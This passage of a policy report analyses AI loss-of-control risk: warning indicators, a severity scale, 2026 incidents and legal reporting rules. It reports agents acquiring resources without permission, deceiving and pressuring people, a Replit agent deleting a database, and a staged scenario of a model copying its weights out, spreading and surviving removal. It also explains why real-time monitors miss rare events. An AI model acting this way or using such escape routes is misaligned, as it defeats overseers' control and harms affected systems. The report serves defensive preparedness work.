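But defenders and attackers often need different details. A hospital can prepare for a worm without knowing which software flaw it will exploit, while an attacker has to know the flaw. Barrett and colleagues suggest that researchers could jointly develop and publish tables of how common types of control loop fail. An agency could then use these tables to analyse its own system and keep the results private. Pistillo and colleagues' method also lets an agency work from its own tests without publishing them.

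Keeping threat models secret also prevents outsiders from checking them. Casper and Mindermann recommend secure arrangements that let outside evaluators examine a model without direct access to its weights, ideally without the developer knowing exactly which tests they run. This would protect both the model and the tests. It wouldn't settle how much the evaluators may publish afterwards, which was the problem with Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment.

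## How would anyone notice in time, and what could then be done?

Most defences against a loss of control work only if somebody notices the trouble early. Scenarios can help because each step should leave some trace. During the Cold War, intelligence agencies similarly reasoned that an enemy would have to move troops and equipment before attacking, so they listed such preparations in advance and watched for them.

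*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this "indications and warning" method to AI. An *indicator* is an event that could happen on the way to a loss of control, such as an AI system taking over computers it has no permission to use. An *indication* is evidence that the event has happened.

### Seven indicators

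The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation and drift. Drift means a model's good behaviour gradually weakens after release, for example through user feedback.

An AI that acquires resources without permission may make unexpected network connections or unusual requests for access, which security staff can log. Scheming is much harder to detect. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for gaps and inconsistencies in a model's written reasoning, but a model that schemed well would leave few of them.

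All seven indicators describe what the AI does, so none measures how much people have come to depend on it. For example, a tax authority could lose its last trained official without triggering any of them. This gap matters because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues think loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, as models gain influence over social and economic decisions.

The report also sets out a scale of severity, from Level 0 to Level 5.

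| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, two or more indicators in the same system, or indicators that become more frequent or sophisticated |
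| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Containment and correction no longer work and harm is spreading at scale; or an AI has pursued misaligned aims on its own, with effects cascading through critical infrastructure |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4 the dangerous systems may already be in wide use, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. In February 2026 they declined to say which level the world had reached.

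### Why Level 2?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on 6 August 2026, placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2: the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's test incidents and the AISI case in which an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer. The institute chose that level because the agents had affected real systems outside the tests and all three cases involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

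A literal reading of the scale supports a higher level. The institute found three indicators in the AISI case, and two in the same system are enough for Level 3. Three in one case is among the criteria for Level 4, though it is unclear from the wording whether that alone is enough. The cases Anthropic disclosed in October are further evidence of the consistent pattern that Level 3 describes.

But a literal reading would rank the 2025 accident in which a Replit agent deleted Jason Lemkin's database at least as high as an attack by 700 agents, because Tkeshelashvili and colleagues had already attributed deception, self-preservation and scheming to the Replit agent. Lemkin reversed the deletion by hand. Counting indicators is a poor measure of severity, especially when the count depends on guesses about an agent's motives.

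The institute's list of conditions the three incidents shared is more useful. Some safety classifiers (filters that detect misuse) were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A company can check for all three before a test begins, whatever it believes about the model's aims.

Real-time monitoring is also difficult because serious incidents are rare. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had reached outside systems. If a monitor had caught all six but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs, staff would have had to investigate about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for every real one. People who see that many false alarms tend to start dismissing them. OpenAI's staff let a run continue even after the real alarm in June.

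### When does an alarm become an emergency?

RAND had studied this step a year before the attack on Hugging Face. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) covers situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic, emergency planners can provide for officials to act before a catastrophe happens.

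They found gaps at three stages:

- **Detection.** Experts don't agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Detection relies mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, and a model may behave differently in a test. Nobody may be watching a modified copy of an open model.
- **Escalation.** Companies' safety policies take different approaches, and there is no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response.
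- **Containment.** Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. Containment may fail if the AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

For detection, Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, standard tests, and more information sharing, including about who is using large amounts of computing power. For escalation, they want developers to write clear procedures and practise them, and governments to consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. Their proposals for containment include measures that developers can apply quickly, better protection for model weights, and more research.

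The incidents of 2026 suggest that escalation deserves more attention than it gets. Both AISI and OpenAI were able to stop their agents once they decided to. If certain alarms had automatically paused a run, OpenAI would have lost some computing time in June and might have prevented the attack in July.

Such rules are hard to write for whole countries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* describes an attempt to design them and concludes that they can't work without agreed definitions and the data to apply them. Loss of control was one of the areas with the weakest definitions.

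Governments have started to rehearse for AI crises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which fifteen to twenty senior officials at a time played cabinet members. In RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack and learned about a week later, in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. According to RAND's summary, correctly identifying the attacker was key to shaping the international response. This delay was realistic, since OpenAI took more than a week to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents.

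### Containing an AI that people no longer control

Gruetzemacher divides the response into two steps. Containment stops the AI from operating freely, for example by cutting off its computers or networks. Neutralisation then removes the threat. Dormant copies may survive on scattered devices, so lifting containment without neutralisation could let the AI operate freely again.

The right form of containment depends on whether the AI is undermining human control intentionally. If it is, Gruetzemacher recommends escalating in stages, because the AI will adapt. Responders would first monitor particular systems more closely and isolate them, then shut down networks and data centres, and finally shut down power and other critical infrastructure. If control is lost by accident, as when many agents interact faster than people can follow, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers like those that halt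 trading on a stock exchange. Companies and regulators could install these now with fairly little political difficulty.

During an incident, it may be hard to tell whether it is an accident or involves an intelligent opponent. OpenAI's agents coordinated without anyone planning it, which resembles an accident, but they also worked around obstacles as an intelligent opponent would. A circuit-breaker is a sensible first response in both cases because people can use it before they know which kind of incident they face.

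If an AI had already spread around the world and threatened humanity, governments might consider far more drastic measures. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone.

| Option | Likely effect on the AI | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Highly uncertain, because buildings shield much of the equipment inside them | Massive damage to power grids and other infrastructure, with a risk of nuclear retaliation |
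| Shutting down the global internet | Could slow its spread and coordination, but would probably be incomplete and wouldn't remove existing copies | Severe disruption to finance, public safety, industry and the military |
| Releasing specialised AI tools to starve it of computing power or delete it | Speculative; more targeted, but perhaps too weak against a capable opponent | Less than the other two, unless the tools themselves get out of control |

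The first two options could easily hurt people more than the AI. Other countries might mistake the pulses for a first strike. An internet shutdown would leave people to organise the clean-up offline, while a very capable AI might find other ways to communicate.

Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work. They could use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to find whatever computing power it could. But a tightly restricted tool might lose, and giving it enough independence to win might make it hard to recall, as with an autonomous cyber weapon.

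Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, that planning with other countries before a crisis would open up better options, and that prevention therefore matters most. These conclusions apply to an extreme case. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he expects to be better whenever people can identify the target. Cutting the power is legally as well as technically difficult, since Colgan and colleagues found that US officials lacked a quick and lawful way to do it.

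Preparation can also make drastic measures less harmful. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to authorise a shutdown if they know that food, medicine and power supplies can withstand it. Stockpiles and backup systems would also help in other disasters, so governments could justify them without first agreeing on how likely a rogue AI is.

### What the law requires

Companies that follow the EU's code of practice must assess four risks, including loss of control, and report serious incidents. These include deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; violations of fundamental rights; and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights, also count, and companies must report them within five days. The attack on Hugging Face might well qualify under that wording.

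California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a higher threshold. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises such a risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Loss of control is one of the causes the law covers. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the deadline for urgent cases as 24 hours.

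A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report harm from a catastrophic risk. They must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk.

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing in August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers that gap a mistake. The threshold keeps minor reports from overwhelming the office, but it also hides the near misses that would be most useful for an early-warning system.

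SB 53 covers one blind spot by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, where a rogue deployment would start. Each violation of the law can cost a large developer up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny. But the public can't get the incident reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the office won't publish its first overview until 2027.

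OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI safety law after the attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Three weeks later, a watchdog called the Midas Project accused the company of breaking the existing law, saying it had not published promised risk assessments, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on advanced AI that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

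### A dry run

The escape scenario shows how these pieces would work together. The table follows its four stages.

| Stage | Who might see it | Who could act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the developer's systems | The developer's security staff | The developer, by stopping the model and the transfer | A rule for when an alarm stops a run |
| Finding computers and money | Cloud companies, banks, owners of hijacked servers | The same organisations, by closing accounts or cleaning machines | A quick warning from the developer, and a way to recognise the AI |
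| Copying itself | Many security teams, each of which sees one break-in | Each team, on its own machines | Somebody to connect the cases |
| Surviving removal | Nobody reliably | Police, cloud companies and governments in several countries | Legal powers, prior agreements, and a way to tell whether any copies remain |

Suppose a model starts copying its weights to an outside server on a Friday evening and the transfer sets off an alarm. The developer's staff have the best chance anyone will get to stop it, because they control the machines and know which model is involved. If they mistake the alarm for a technical fault, the copy may be running elsewhere by Monday.

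From then on, the developer knows what has escaped but depends on the cloud companies to reach it, and they don't know what they are hosting. SB 53 wouldn't treat the theft as a reportable incident unless somebody had been hurt, and the EU code would allow the developer five days to report it. In Palisade's tests, a model crossed three continents in under three hours. Those machines were easy targets, but the developer would still have to warn the large cloud companies within hours, and directly, since reporting to a regulator wouldn't shut down the servers. If the AI's weights were public from the start, there might be no developer who knew anything had happened.

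At the third stage, a hospital that found an intruder on its server would probably treat it as an ordinary crime. Hugging Face recognised an autonomous agent partly because it uses AI in its defences, and many organisations don't. Somebody would have to compare reports from many victims and notice that the intruders were installing the same model.

The last stage has no obvious end. A search that found 99% of 500 copies would leave five, and one could be enough to spread again if the same vulnerable servers were still online. The authorities would therefore have to get those servers secured as well as delete the copies, and some of the owners would be in countries that had no agreement to help.
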